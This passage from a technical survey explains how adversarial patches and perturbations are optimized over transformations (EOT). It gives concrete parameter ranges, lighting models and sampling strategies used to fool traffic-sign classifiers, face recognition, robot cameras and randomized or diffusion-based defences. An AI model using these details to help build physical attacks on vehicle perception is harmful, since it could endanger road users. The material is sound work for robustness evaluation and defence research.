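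The third row gives k, and dividing by k gives the position in the view. For example, if q₁₁, q₂₂ and q₃₃ are 1, q₃₁ is 0.001, and the other entries are 0, then k is 1.1 at u_s = 100 and 0.9 at u_s = −100. Vertical edges at those two positions, each 200 pixels tall in the source, become about 182 and 222 pixels tall in the view.

Multiplying all nine entries by the same number changes k but not the position, so only eight are free. *TRAP* (2026) uses such a map to place a patch that lies on a table into the camera image. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) does the same for a robot's camera. The division makes the map nonlinear in the coordinates, but the output is still linear in the colours because each output pixel is a weighted average of source pixels at positions the attacker knows. The gradient therefore passes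 back through the transpose of A as before.

Four points with known positions in both images give the eight equations needed to determine the perspective map. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, used this to render patches onto photographs of real traffic signs, taking four points from the outline of each sign. Triangular signs have only three such points, so they used an affine map for those. To check realism, they photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch and compared the corner positions of the real and rendered patches. The average error was 34% smaller with the perspective map than with shifting and scaling alone, and 16% smaller than with an affine map.

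### Lighting, noise and clipping

The usual lighting model multiplies every pixel value by a gain γ and adds an offset β:

$$t(x)=\gamma x+\beta$$

A gain of 1.3 and an offset of −0.05 turn a pixel value of 0.40 into 0.47. The gain also scales the perturbation, turning a change of 0.030 into 0.039, while the offset leaves it unchanged. Dim light with a gain of 0.5 therefore halves both the perturbation and the picture's contrast, and random offsets alone would not prepare an attack for this.

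Hingun and colleagues estimated the offset and gain from the sign's pixel values. They set the offset to the 20th percentile and the gain to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If these percentiles are 0.15 and 0.60, a black patch pixel appears as 0.15 and a white one as 0.60. This method matched the photographs about as well as more elaborate methods, but it left an average error of 0.11 in the pixel values, more than three times a perturbation budget of 8/255. When they rendered patches without the lighting step, the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points for the YOLOF detector and by 14 for Faster R-CNN. An unadjusted patch keeps its full contrast in a dim scene, so tests that skip this step make the attack look more effective than it would be.

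Camera noise adds a random number to every pixel value: t(x) = x + η, where each entry of η comes from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The gradient passes through unchanged. Noise with σ = 0.1 is typically about three times as large as a perturbation of 8/255, but under Luo and colleagues' linear account it should do little harm, because its effects on the score mostly cancel while the perturbation's add up. If all the values of a 299-by-299 colour image had weights of equal size, the perturbation would move the score about 160 times as far as typical noise. Kurakin and colleagues' tests with simulated noise showed that networks are more sensitive to noise than this estimate implies, which is a good reason to include noise in T.

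After these steps, some values may fall below 0 or above 1, and the program has to clip them, much as a camera sensor saturates in bright light. A pixel value of 0.80 with a gain of 1.5 becomes 1.20, which clips to 1. Raising the pixel to 0.83 changes nothing in that view, so its gradient there is zero, and only views with less light can contribute to its update. Without clipping, the optimizer would count changes that a camera could not record.

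### Rendering a solid object

For a solid object in a fixed pose, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues write the rendering of the texture x as Mx + b. Each row of M lists how much every texture pixel contributes to one pixel of the rendered image, and b holds the background. Suppose a texture has three pixels and the image has two:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3&0\\0&0.4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

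The top image pixel mixes two texture pixels. The bottom one lies on the object's edge and is 40% object and 60% background. The background has a brightness of 0.5, so it contributes 0.3. The third texture pixel faces away from the camera.

The texture gradient is the transpose of M times the image gradient. If the image gradient is (1, −2), the texture gradient is (0.7, −0.5, 0). The third entry is zero because that texture pixel is hidden in this pose, and it can receive a gradient only from poses in which it is visible.

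Ordinary rendering software already computes which texture coordinates appear at each screen pixel. The researchers modified a renderer to return these coordinates and built M from them, so they did not have to differentiate the whole renderer. A different pose brings different parts of the texture into view, so the program recomputes M and b for every pose it samples. It does not need a derivative with respect to the pose, because EOT draws the pose at random.

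### The ranges for images, simulated objects and prints

The table below combines the ranges of T that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues published for their three kinds of experiment. They drew each parameter independently and uniformly from its range, including the standard deviation of the normal distribution from which they sampled the noise.

| Parameter | Flat images | Simulated 3D objects | Printed 3D objects |
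|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 | – | – |
| Camera distance | – | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any |
| Translation | any within bounds | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background colour (red, green, blue) | – | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1, 1) |
| Lighting offset | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Lighting gain | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
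| Offset per colour channel | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Gain per colour channel | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

The solid objects could face in any direction, but their distance from the camera varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. An object looks about 1.2 times as large at the nearest distance as at the farthest. The paper also mentions varied lighting for the simulated objects, but its list of ranges for them omits lighting.

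The researchers added the last five rows for the printed objects to cover differences between the simulation and a photograph. The lighting gain and offset model brighter and darker surroundings, and the added noise models noise from the camera sensor. With the maximum gain of 2.0 and an offset of zero, any pixel value above 0.5 saturates.

The separate gains and offsets for red, green and blue account for printing errors, since colours varied from one 3D print to the next. Under these ranges alone, a red value of 0.60 could come out between 0.27 and 0.93. The researchers expected that a more accurate printer or a finer model of its colours would have allowed a smaller perturbation. The 2026 attack on robot cameras models the colours by photographing a printed colour chart with the robot's camera and fitting a fixed colour correction to the result.

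The distribution of transformations, T, is a proxy that simulates real viewing conditions, which nobody can model perfectly. EOT gives no guarantee for views outside T.

### What independent draws leave out

Attackers still choose ranges in much the same way. *The Outline of Deception*, from December 2025, independently samples rotation within ±15 degrees, scale between 0.9 and 1.1, a brightness factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and a contrast factor between 0.9 and 1.1. *Vision Transformers* allows rotation within ±20 degrees and a contrast factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and approximates changes of viewing angle with shear. Neither set of ranges is based on measurements of the places where a camera would see the patch.

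Real conditions vary together. For example, a car may approach a sign that faces the traffic and stands three metres to the side of the car's path. From 30 metres away, a forward-facing camera on the car sees the sign about 6 degrees off its axis. At 5 metres the angle is 31 degrees, and the sign is six times as wide in the image. Sampling angle and scale independently also produces small signs at steep angles and large signs seen head-on, which this car would never meet. Optimizing for those views as well sacrifices some success in the views that do occur.

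A car passes most roadside signs on the same side. When *AdvScene* tested patches in reconstructed driving scenes, this one-sided path made their success fall off unevenly as the camera moved left or right. A range of viewing angles centred on the frontal view, such as ±20 degrees, covers both sides equally.

A single gain and offset change the whole picture evenly, but the shadow of a branch might darken only half a sign. A highlight on a glossy surface adds light in one spot, whatever the colour underneath, and moves when the camera moves. The formula Ax + b can represent both effects, with a shadow as a gain that varies from pixel to pixel and a highlight as a local addition to b. Attackers leave them out because they are harder to generate realistically.

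Simulating the patch as a flat picture pasted into an image can also badly mispredict its real success rate. *AdvScene* compared pasted patches with photographs of printed ones in seven scenes, using one classifier. Across all views, the success rates were fairly close, at 51.72% for pasted patches and 45.26% for real ones. But within one metre and at angles above 45 degrees, pasting predicted a success rate of 59.85%, while the real rate was 0.19%.

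The paper attributes this to pasted patches keeping too much of their front-facing appearance when the real ones are seen from the side. This can't be the full explanation, because the real patches succeeded in 66.89% of photographs taken at similar angles from one to three metres away. Pasting also underestimated the success of patches seen nearly head-on, so the overall average concealed errors in opposite directions.

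### Ranges taken from roads and measured scenes

The ranges can instead come from the place where the attack will happen. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, did this for an attack that shines an infrared flashlight through a printed film onto a traffic sign. They assumed a sign height of 2 metres and a camera height of 1.5 metres, and allowed perspective changes of ±35 degrees horizontally and vertically. They limited rotation to ±6 degrees, enough to cover imperfect mounting, because road signs usually hang straight. They simulated signs as small as 18 by 18 pixels, the smallest size the network could still classify. They also varied lightness by ±20%, shifted the pattern by up to 5 pixels to allow for misalignment, and added motion blur.

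These choices are easier to defend than round numbers, but not all of them fit the geometry. With a height difference of half a metre, the vertical angle reaches 35 degrees only when the camera is about 0.7 metres from the sign. A car on the road will rarely get that close. The horizontal range is more plausible, since a sign three metres to the side reaches 35 degrees at a distance of about 4.3 metres.

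Lighting can also be modelled more physically. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, argue that simulations usually omit or oversimplify illumination. For their camouflage patterns on cars, they sample a camera pitch, a compass direction, a distance and an environment map (an image of the light arriving from all directions). Their renderer stores the surface's colour separately from the light falling on it, so it can show the same pattern under different lighting. In physical tests, the detectors' average precision fell 6.12% further than with the best competing attack. The method also changes how the optimizer treats difficult views, so this gain cannot be attributed to the lighting model alone.

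Hingun and colleagues measured a perspective map, gain and offset for each of 14,651 signs in street photographs. An attacker can sample all the parameters of one sign together instead of sampling each separately, so a distant sign in poor light keeps the size, angle and contrast it had in the photograph. The rendered patch still lacks shadows and highlights. Hingun and colleagues optimized their patches on only 5 or 50 of these images per class of sign, to leave enough for testing, and they acknowledge that an attacker might benefit from using more.

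## How many transformations to sample

EOT estimates the mean over all transformations from a small random sample, so every gradient step contains some error. Sampling more transformations reduces the error but requires more computation per step. Published attacks have used anything from one transformation per step to a thousand.

### How fast the error shrinks

Take the gradient for one pixel, and let m be its mean over all transformations and s its standard deviation. The attacker draws n transformations independently and averages their gradients. This average is an unbiased estimate of m, whatever n is. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n gradients has variance ns², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

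$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\Big)=\frac{s^2}{n}$$

The typical error is the square root of this, s/√n. Halving it takes four times as many transformations, and so four times as much computation, because each transformation needs its own forward and backward pass through the model. A graphics processor can run many of these passes at once, so the elapsed time may grow more slowly than the computation.

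Spreading the draws evenly can reduce the error with almost no extra computation. Suppose the only transformation is a rotation between −45 and 45 degrees. The attacker can divide this range into ten bands of 9 degrees and draw one angle from each, instead of drawing all ten from the whole range. The estimate stays unbiased, and if the gradient rose in proportion to the angle, its variance would be 100 times smaller. The variance falls much less when the gradient varies irregularly with the angle, or when scale, lighting and noise matter as much as rotation.

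### Why noise affects sign steps

PGD usually takes the sign of the averaged gradient, which makes small errors matter more. Suppose a pixel's gradient has mean m = 0.1 and standard deviation s = 1 across transformations. If the errors in the average of n sampled gradients follow a bell curve, the estimated sign is right with probability Φ(√n·m/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

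| Transformations per step | Typical error | Sign is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 67% |
| 40 | 0.16 | 74% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 98% |

Even with 40 transformations, the pixel moves the wrong way in about one step in four. A pixel with an almost random gradient moves as far as one whose gradient agrees in every view.

### Averaging over many steps

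An attack takes many steps, though, so later steps can correct a wrong move. If the attacker draws new transformations at each step, the errors are independent and partly cancel. In the example, 40 steps with one transformation each move the pixel in the right direction overall about 69% of the time, compared with 74% for a single step that averages 40 gradients. Averaging before taking the sign is slightly more efficient, but the 40 small steps can respond to changes in the gradient.

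Clipping undoes less of this averaging when the steps are smaller. Suppose the same pixel may change by at most 8/255, and the attacker samples one transformation per step. With steps of 1/255, the pixel moves back and forth across its permitted range, and its average change in the useful direction is only about 3.4/255. With steps a tenth as large, random errors cancel before they can move the pixel far, and the average change rises to about 7.4/255. Reaching that average takes roughly a thousand steps, so the attacker is taking more steps instead of sampling more transformations per step.

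Momentum averages over time more directly. The attacker keeps a running total v, multiplies it by a factor μ below 1 at each step, and adds the new gradient:

$$v\leftarrow \mu v+g$$

With μ = 0.9, the running total is about as noisy, relative to its size, as an average of 19 separate gradients. In the example, its sign is right about 67% of the time even with one transformation per step. But the older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the image, so a very high μ makes the attack slow to change direction.

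### Sample sizes in practice

For their solid objects, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 poses. Computing a new pose took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step, which left at least 8 new poses per step. Reuse saves rendering work, but every pose still needs a pass through the network to get a new gradient, because the texture has changed. With maximum reuse, 100 steps cover 832 different poses instead of 4,000. Successive steps then share much of their error, so it averages out more slowly.

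Later attacks often sample far fewer transformations. The traffic-sign attack in *The Outline of Deception* samples four per step because computation grows linearly with the sample size. The sampling errors also average out over the many steps that train its patch generator.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) also uses four transformations per step, for a total of 600 random resizings and crops over 150 steps. The attack alters an image's compressed representation inside the image generator Stable Diffusion, and aims to make the decoded picture fool networks other than the one used to compute it. Adding the transformations raised the average success rate on other networks from 96.8% to 98.1%, or from 82.0% to 90.3% when the attack also smoothed the perturbation. The researchers varied the number of steps, the smoothing and the pixel budget, but not the number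 of transformations, so it is unclear whether two would have worked as well or whether ten would have worked better.

### Randomized defences that fall to one sample

The best evidence on sample sizes comes from defences that randomly transform each input before classifying it. An attacker who knows the defence can sample from the same distribution of transformations, so a failed attack suggests a problem with the optimization. A physical attack may instead fail because the simulation was unrealistic.

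In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to break several randomized defences, including one that randomly resized and padded images. EOT then became the standard way to test randomized models, on the reasoning that the gradient from a single random draw is not the correct gradient of the whole defence. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) checked whether averaging gradients over many draws had been necessary by repeating untargeted attacks on five defences with only one draw per step. The table lists each defence by its first author.

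| Defence | With EOT: steps × samples | Success | One sample: steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Against Xie's defence, which resizes and pads images, the attack needed 150 times fewer gradients without EOT. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "implicit expectation across iterations", the averaging over time described above. In three of the five cases they also took smaller steps. EOT still had a small advantage against Roth's defence. Both attacks computed 4,000 gradients, and averaging 40 per step raised the success rate by 3.9 percentage points.

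The test closest to the problem of changing views used random rotation as the defence. The defence rotated each of 1,000 ImageNet images by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, and the attacker had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 50 gradients per image. With ten steps of five rotations each, untargeted attacks succeeded on 100% of images and targeted attacks on 99.0%. Fifty steps with one rotation each gave the same results. An attacker whose adversarial examples only have to survive rotation can divide the gradients either way.

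Averaging becomes worthwhile when the randomness is stronger. Gao and colleagues attacked a defence that adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, PGD with one sample per step did well given enough steps. At a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 steps of ten samples reached a targeted success rate of 40.3%, while 1,000 steps of one sample reached 34.8%.

Strong randomness also hurts the classifier's accuracy, so defenders usually retrain the network on transformed images. Gao and colleagues found that this retraining removed much of the protection. The better the network classified randomly transformed images, the more often the attack succeeded.

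### A defence that more samples did not break

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin et al., 2022) studies a case in which ordinary EOT did badly. The defence was a tuned version of BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms). It draws 14 transformations from 18 types, including blur, flips, noise and JPEG compression, and applies them in random order and at random strengths. The classifier averages its class probabilities over 20 such sequences.

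On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this model classified 89.0% of images correctly without an attack. The researchers' improved attack lowered its accuracy to 6.3%. The usual EOT attack, with ε = 16/255 and ten samples per step, lowered it only to 70.8%, which would have made the defence look strong. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, where accuracy was 33.8% under the usual attack and 29.9% under the improved one.

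The next table shows how accuracy on Imagenette changed with the number of samples and steps. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | 5 samples, 200 steps | 10 samples, 200 steps | 20 samples, 200 steps | 10 samples, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual EOT | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% | 71.7% |
| Linear loss | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| Linear loss, altered gradients | 66.9% | 62.6% | 59.6% | 51.7% |

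Quadrupling the sample size did not strengthen the usual attack. For the attack in the bottom row, it lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, while quadrupling the number of steps lowered it by about 11. Adding steps was the better use of compute here, although the extra steps have to run one after another.

The usual attack did not benefit from more samples, partly because its objective did not match the defence. The attack averages the cross-entropy loss over the random draws, while the defence averages the class probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. The optimizer can therefore waste steps on draws that already fool the model. More samples give a better estimate of the attack's objective but do not fix this mismatch.

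The linear loss averages the logits, the scores that the network converts to class probabilities, and subtracts the true class's average from that of the highest-scoring wrong class. As long as the same wrong class scores highest, this difference is linear in the logits, so a small sample of transformations gives an unbiased gradient.

That is not true of the logarithm of an averaged probability, which some EOT software computes. With one sample, this quantity is identical to the usual EOT objective, and as the sample grows, it approaches the logarithm of the true mean. Changing the sample size in such software therefore also changes what the attack optimizes.

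The altered gradients in the bottom row give less weight to the network's main processing blocks and more to the shortcuts around them, which made the gradients from different draws agree more closely. The last improvement was a form of momentum that averages several running totals with different values of μ, so the attacker does not have to find the best value. Without momentum, the other changes left accuracy at 51%, and momentum with the usual loss left it at 23%. The full attack needed all three changes and took more than 1,000 steps to level off.

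Sitawarin and colleagues attribute these gains to lower gradient variance. When gradient signs are recorded as +1 and −1, a variance of 1 means that both signs are equally likely, and the researchers measured 0.97 for the usual attack. If all pixels behaved alike, each sample would agree with the majority sign about 59% of the time, so the 54% in the earlier example is plausible.

When the researchers applied the same types of transformation in the same order to all ten samples within a step, the variance fell to 0.94 and accuracy under the usual attack fell from 70.8% to 51.4%. The lower variance cannot fully explain the stronger attack, because sharing one order stops the differences between orders from averaging out within a step, which makes the estimate of the overall gradient worse. Perhaps a step is more useful when it makes clear progress against one order than when it compromises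 between ten.

Averaging also cannot correct inaccurate gradients. BaRT's original evaluation used a technique called BPDA, which replaced the gradients of the transformations with those of small networks trained to imitate them. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a version of BaRT whose transformations all had usable gradients. With 40 steps of EOT, the attack using BPDA left accuracy at 65.3%, while the attack using exact gradients lowered it to 26.1%.

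### Purification with diffusion models

The same problems now affect tests of diffusion-based purification. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds noise to an image to drown out the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier. Every run uses new noise, and the results can differ visibly. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), the classifier can misclassify an image on one run that it otherwise gets right.

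Attackers have largely settled on 20 samples per step. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) calls PGD with EOT the "golden standard" for testing purification defences and uses 20, as do *Divide and Conquer* (2025), *NADD* (2026) and *AMRM-Pure* (2026). *AMRM-Pure* uses 200 steps, so an attack on one image requires 4,000 gradients, each computed through the whole purification process. One successful attack in *Keep It Real* took two days on two A100 processors. Because the attacks need so much computation, *NADD* and *AMRM-Pure* report results on subsets of 512 images.

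Exact gradients also take a lot of memory, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the original tests of DiffPure, an early purification defence, used approximate gradients and found an accuracy under attack of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute exact gradients by saving only the image after each denoising step and recomputing the rest when needed. With 20 samples per step and ε = 8/255, their attack reduced the accuracy of this type of defence to 42.75%, showing that much of the apparent robustness had come from poor gradients.

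Du and colleagues also varied the number of random purification runs used to judge the finished image, a separate choice from the number used to compute it. When they averaged 50 runs instead of relying on one, accuracy on clean images rose from 89.0% to 93.3%. Accuracy under their own attack fell from 45.7% to 42.8%, but under an earlier attack, DiffAttack, it rose from 55.5% to 61.6%. Averaging evens out lucky and unlucky runs, so it restores the right answer when an attack has only made errors more frequent, but confirms the error when the attack has moved the typical prediction to a wrong class.

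An evaluation that stops at the first error exaggerates an attack's success, because the model might have been correct on the next random draw. Stopping early can also weaken the attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, usually stops working on an image once the model errs. Combined with EOT, it left Sitawarin and colleagues' defence with 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 70.8% under ordinary EOT.

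More test draws give a more precise estimate of the success rate for changing views as well. If an object fools the model in 90% of all views, the standard error of the estimate is 3 percentage points with 100 random views and about 1 point with 1,000.

A defender can also remove the randomness, which makes EOT unnecessary. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a purifier that uses a fixed random seed, which the attacker is allowed to know, so the same image always produces the same output. The paper reports 69.08% accuracy under a 20-step attack. But that attack relies on BPDA's approximate gradients, and both Sitawarin and colleagues and Du and colleagues found that such approximations can make a weak defence look strong.

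## Earlier methods that used several views

Optimizing one perturbation over several inputs predates EOT. By the summer of 2017, researchers had fitted one perturbation to a set of portraits and another to thousands of unrelated photographs. An attack on road signs that used photographs of the sign appeared in the same month as EOT. These methods differ in what changes from one input to the next and in whether the inputs come from a camera or a simulation. Both choices affect whether the perturbation works on inputs that the optimizer never used.

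### Eyeglass frames fitted to a set of portraits

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face-recognition networks mistake the wearer for someone else. Two photographs of the same person are never identical, so a pattern fitted to one of them may fail on the next. The attacker therefore collects K photographs, x₁ to x_K, and looks for a single pattern that works on all of them:

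$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid x_k+\delta)$$

The perturbation δ is zero outside the frames, and y_adv is the person the attacker wants to impersonate. In the untargeted version, which the researchers call dodging, the attacker instead lowers the probability of the wearer's own identity. The formula is the EOT objective with a fixed list of photographs in place of the transformation distribution T.

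To test dodging, the researchers trained one network to recognize ten people and another to recognize 143. Both groups included the paper's first three authors, who wore the glasses in the tests. The networks correctly identified 97.43% and 96.75%, respectively, of test images of people without the glasses. With the glasses on, all three authors avoided recognition at least 80% of the time.

Impersonation was less reliable. One wearer passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. The test used three wearers and randomly chosen targets, so it shows that the attack can work but gives little evidence of how often it would work for other people.

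The photographs also covered a narrow range of views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues describe the perturbations as universal over portraits taken head-on from a single viewpoint. Such perturbations may be enough to fool a login camera that people face directly, but a car's camera records a road sign from many distances and angles. A follow-up by Sharif and colleagues, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), reported eyeglass frames that were more robust than those of earlier approaches.

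### One perturbation for thousands of images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, varied the picture itself. They looked for one perturbation that changes a network's answer on most photographs, whatever the subject. Write ŷ(x) for the class that the network gives to image x, X for the distribution of images and r for the share of images to be fooled. The attacker needs a δ that satisfies

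$$\Pr_{x\sim X}\big[\hat y(x+\delta)\neq\hat y(x)\big]\ge r\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The success rate in this condition has no useful gradient, so the algorithm works through the images one at a time. If the current δ already fools the network on an image, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise it finds the smallest further change that would alter the network's prediction, adds it to δ and brings δ back within the budget. A change made for one image can undo the effect on another, so the algorithm makes several passes until δ fools the network on the required share of images.

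The researchers computed their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, with ε = 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They added each perturbation to the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. The perturbations changed the answers of six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of these images. For every network, this rate was within two percentage points of the rate on the 10,000 training images.

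With only 500 images, the perturbation for GoogLeNet fooled a little over 30% of the validation images, compared with 78.9% for the full 10,000. Even the lower figure surprised the researchers, because 500 images cannot include one from each of the 1,000 classes. These results mean that a fixed set of inputs can be enough for an attacker if the set is large.

But the perturbation kept the same position in every picture, so these results do not cover changes of view.

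### Five fixed zoom levels against the whole range

Athalye and Sutskever tested in July 2017 whether a few fixed views could replace random sampling. They started with a picture of a cat, chose "oil filter" as the target class and set ε = 0.05, which is about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255. The perturbation had to fool Inception v3 at every zoom level from 1× to 5×. If t_s enlarges the image by a factor s, the three attacks they compared maximize

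$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PGD:}\quad&\log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid t_1(x'))\\
\text{Ensemble:}\quad&\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid t_{s_k}(x'))\\
\text{EOT:}\quad&\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid t_s(x'))\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The ensemble uses the same five zoom levels, s₁ to s₅, throughout the attack, whereas in EOT the attacker draws s at random from the whole range at every step.

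The network classified the PGD image as an oil filter only at 1× zoom. The ensemble image worked at all five zoom levels it was optimized for but failed between them, while the EOT image worked across the whole range.

The ensemble had overfitted, meaning that it did well on the examples used for fitting and badly on new ones. The optimizer had five examples to fit and hundreds of thousands of pixel values to adjust, so it could fit each zoom level separately without finding anything the levels had in common.

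The linear account from Luo and colleagues gives a way to estimate how well this works. Suppose each of the five zoom levels has its own best pattern of positive and negative pixel changes, the patterns are unrelated, and the attacker combines them by majority vote at each pixel. The combined pattern matches any one of the five at 69% of the pixels and differs at 31%, so it keeps about 38% of the strength of an attack on that level alone. At a sixth zoom level whose best pattern is unrelated to these, it matches at half the pixels and has no effect on average.

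At ε = 0.05, 38% of full strength is roughly equal to the strength of a single-view attack at ε = 5/255. Athalye's single-view attack on another cat picture needed only 2/255, so the ensemble was probably stronger than it needed to be at its five levels.

The same calculation shows that EOT could not have succeeded if the patterns for all zoom levels were unrelated, because a majority vote among 1,000 unrelated patterns keeps only about 2.5% of the strength of each. The best patterns for nearby zoom levels must therefore overlap, and a likely reason is that they are coarse. A one-pixel shift gives every pixel the wrong sign if the stripes are one pixel wide, but only 5% of the pixels if the stripes are 20 pixels wide.

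A denser set of fixed zoom levels might also have worked. In Athalye's OpenAI post, a zoom of 1.002 was enough to undo one ordinary perturbation. If every perturbation were that fragile, covering 1× to 5× would take about 800 levels. Coarser perturbations would need fewer, but the number of combinations grows quickly when other conditions vary too. Ten values each for zoom, rotation, brightness and two directions of shift make 100,000 combinations. Random sampling covers such a range without trying every combination, and the attacker can keep drawing new views throughout the attack.

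The test shows that five levels were too few for this picture and this target, but not how many would have been enough. Generalization seems to depend on the size of the set as well as on whether it changes, since universal perturbations made from 10,000 fixed images generalized almost perfectly.

### Road signs optimized over photographs

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, used photographs to cover changes of view. They took 34 pictures of a road sign from different distances and angles and in different light, cropped each to the sign and resized it to the network's input size. Their targeted objective resembles the one for eyeglass frames, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation:

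$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid x_k+\delta)-\lambda\|\delta\|_p$$

A mask confines δ to the sign, because an attacker cannot control the background. Another term favours printable colours. For one attack, the mask covered the whole sign, and the researchers printed a full-size poster to lay over it. For the others, the mask limited δ to stickers, which either spelled "LOVE HATE" or were black and white rectangles.

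The researchers photographed the finished stop signs from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed most of the signs while driving towards them and classified every tenth frame. They tested the signs on two networks. LISA-CNN recognized 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy, and the target class was a speed limit of 45. GTSRB*-CNN was trained mainly on German signs and had 95% accuracy, and the target class was a speed limit of 80.

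| Network and perturbation | Standing camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, poster | 15 of 15 | 37 of 37 |
| LISA-CNN, lettering | 10 of 15 | – |
| LISA-CNN, rectangles | 15 of 15 | 28 of 33 |
| GTSRB*-CNN, rectangles | 12 of 15 | 28 of 32 |

These samples are small. Even 15 successes in 15 independent photographs would be compatible with a true success rate of about 82%, and neighbouring video frames are far from independent. Still, the results contradict the claim by Lu and colleagues that a moving camera makes such attacks harmless, at least for a network that receives an image already cropped to the sign. A car must first detect the sign in the scene, and Wiyatno and colleagues noted in 2019 that several studies had found these signs ineffective against object detectors.

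Both attacks failed at close range, which the photographs did not cover well. The lettering failed five times, all at 5 or 10 feet, and succeeded at every position from 15 feet outwards. In the driving tests, the rectangles stopped working when the car came within about 5 feet. Evtimov and colleagues explained that they had designed the attack for greater distances and could add closer photographs to the set. They also argued that a car that close could no longer react in time.

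The perturbation itself probably explains part of why 34 photographs were enough here when five zoom levels were not. A few solid rectangles leave the optimizer far less room to overfit than hundreds of thousands of independent pixel values, and large blocks of black and white survive small shifts. LISA-CNN also shrinks every sign to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most fine detail before classification.

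To decide where to put the rectangles, the researchers first ran the attack with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The changes were concentrated in a few small regions, so the researchers shaped the mask to cover those. This may explain why the rectangles did better than the lettering, whose shape they had chosen to resemble graffiti.

### What the final version added, and who came first

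In its first form, the road-sign attack used only photographs. The final version, with Kevin Eykholt as first author, also samples synthetic changes: random crops, different brightness and spatial transformations. It moves the perturbation to match each view of the sign. Leaving out the printability term, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim V}\big[\log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid x+t(\delta))\big]-\lambda\|\delta\|_p$$

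V is a distribution over views, some photographed and some computed. Each view consists of an image x of the sign and a transformation t that puts the perturbation δ in the right place on the sign. The first version added the same δ to every cropped photograph, which is accurate only if cropping and resizing align the signs well.

This is very close to EOT. If t is linear, applying it to a perturbed sign gives the transformed sign plus the transformed perturbation. The final version keeps the transformed perturbation but allows a real photograph to replace the transformed sign.

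Evtimov and colleagues call their method the first to produce physical adversarial examples that withstand different viewing conditions, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues call EOT the first algorithm to produce robust adversarial examples. Both methods appeared in July 2017, and Athalye and colleagues describe the road-sign work as concurrent. Sharif and colleagues had already published the idea of optimizing over several photographs in 2016.

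Evtimov and colleagues altered full-size signs and filmed them from a moving car. They objected that Athalye and Sutskever had only printed whole pictures, background included, and tested them in a laboratory. In the 2018 EOT paper, Athalye and colleagues replied that the road-sign attack had been tested on few examples and nonstandard classifiers, and that it did not extend to solid objects. EOT's distinctive contribution was a general method in which the attacker can draw unlimited transformations from a distribution and compute a gradient through each one.

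### Patches trained for any scene

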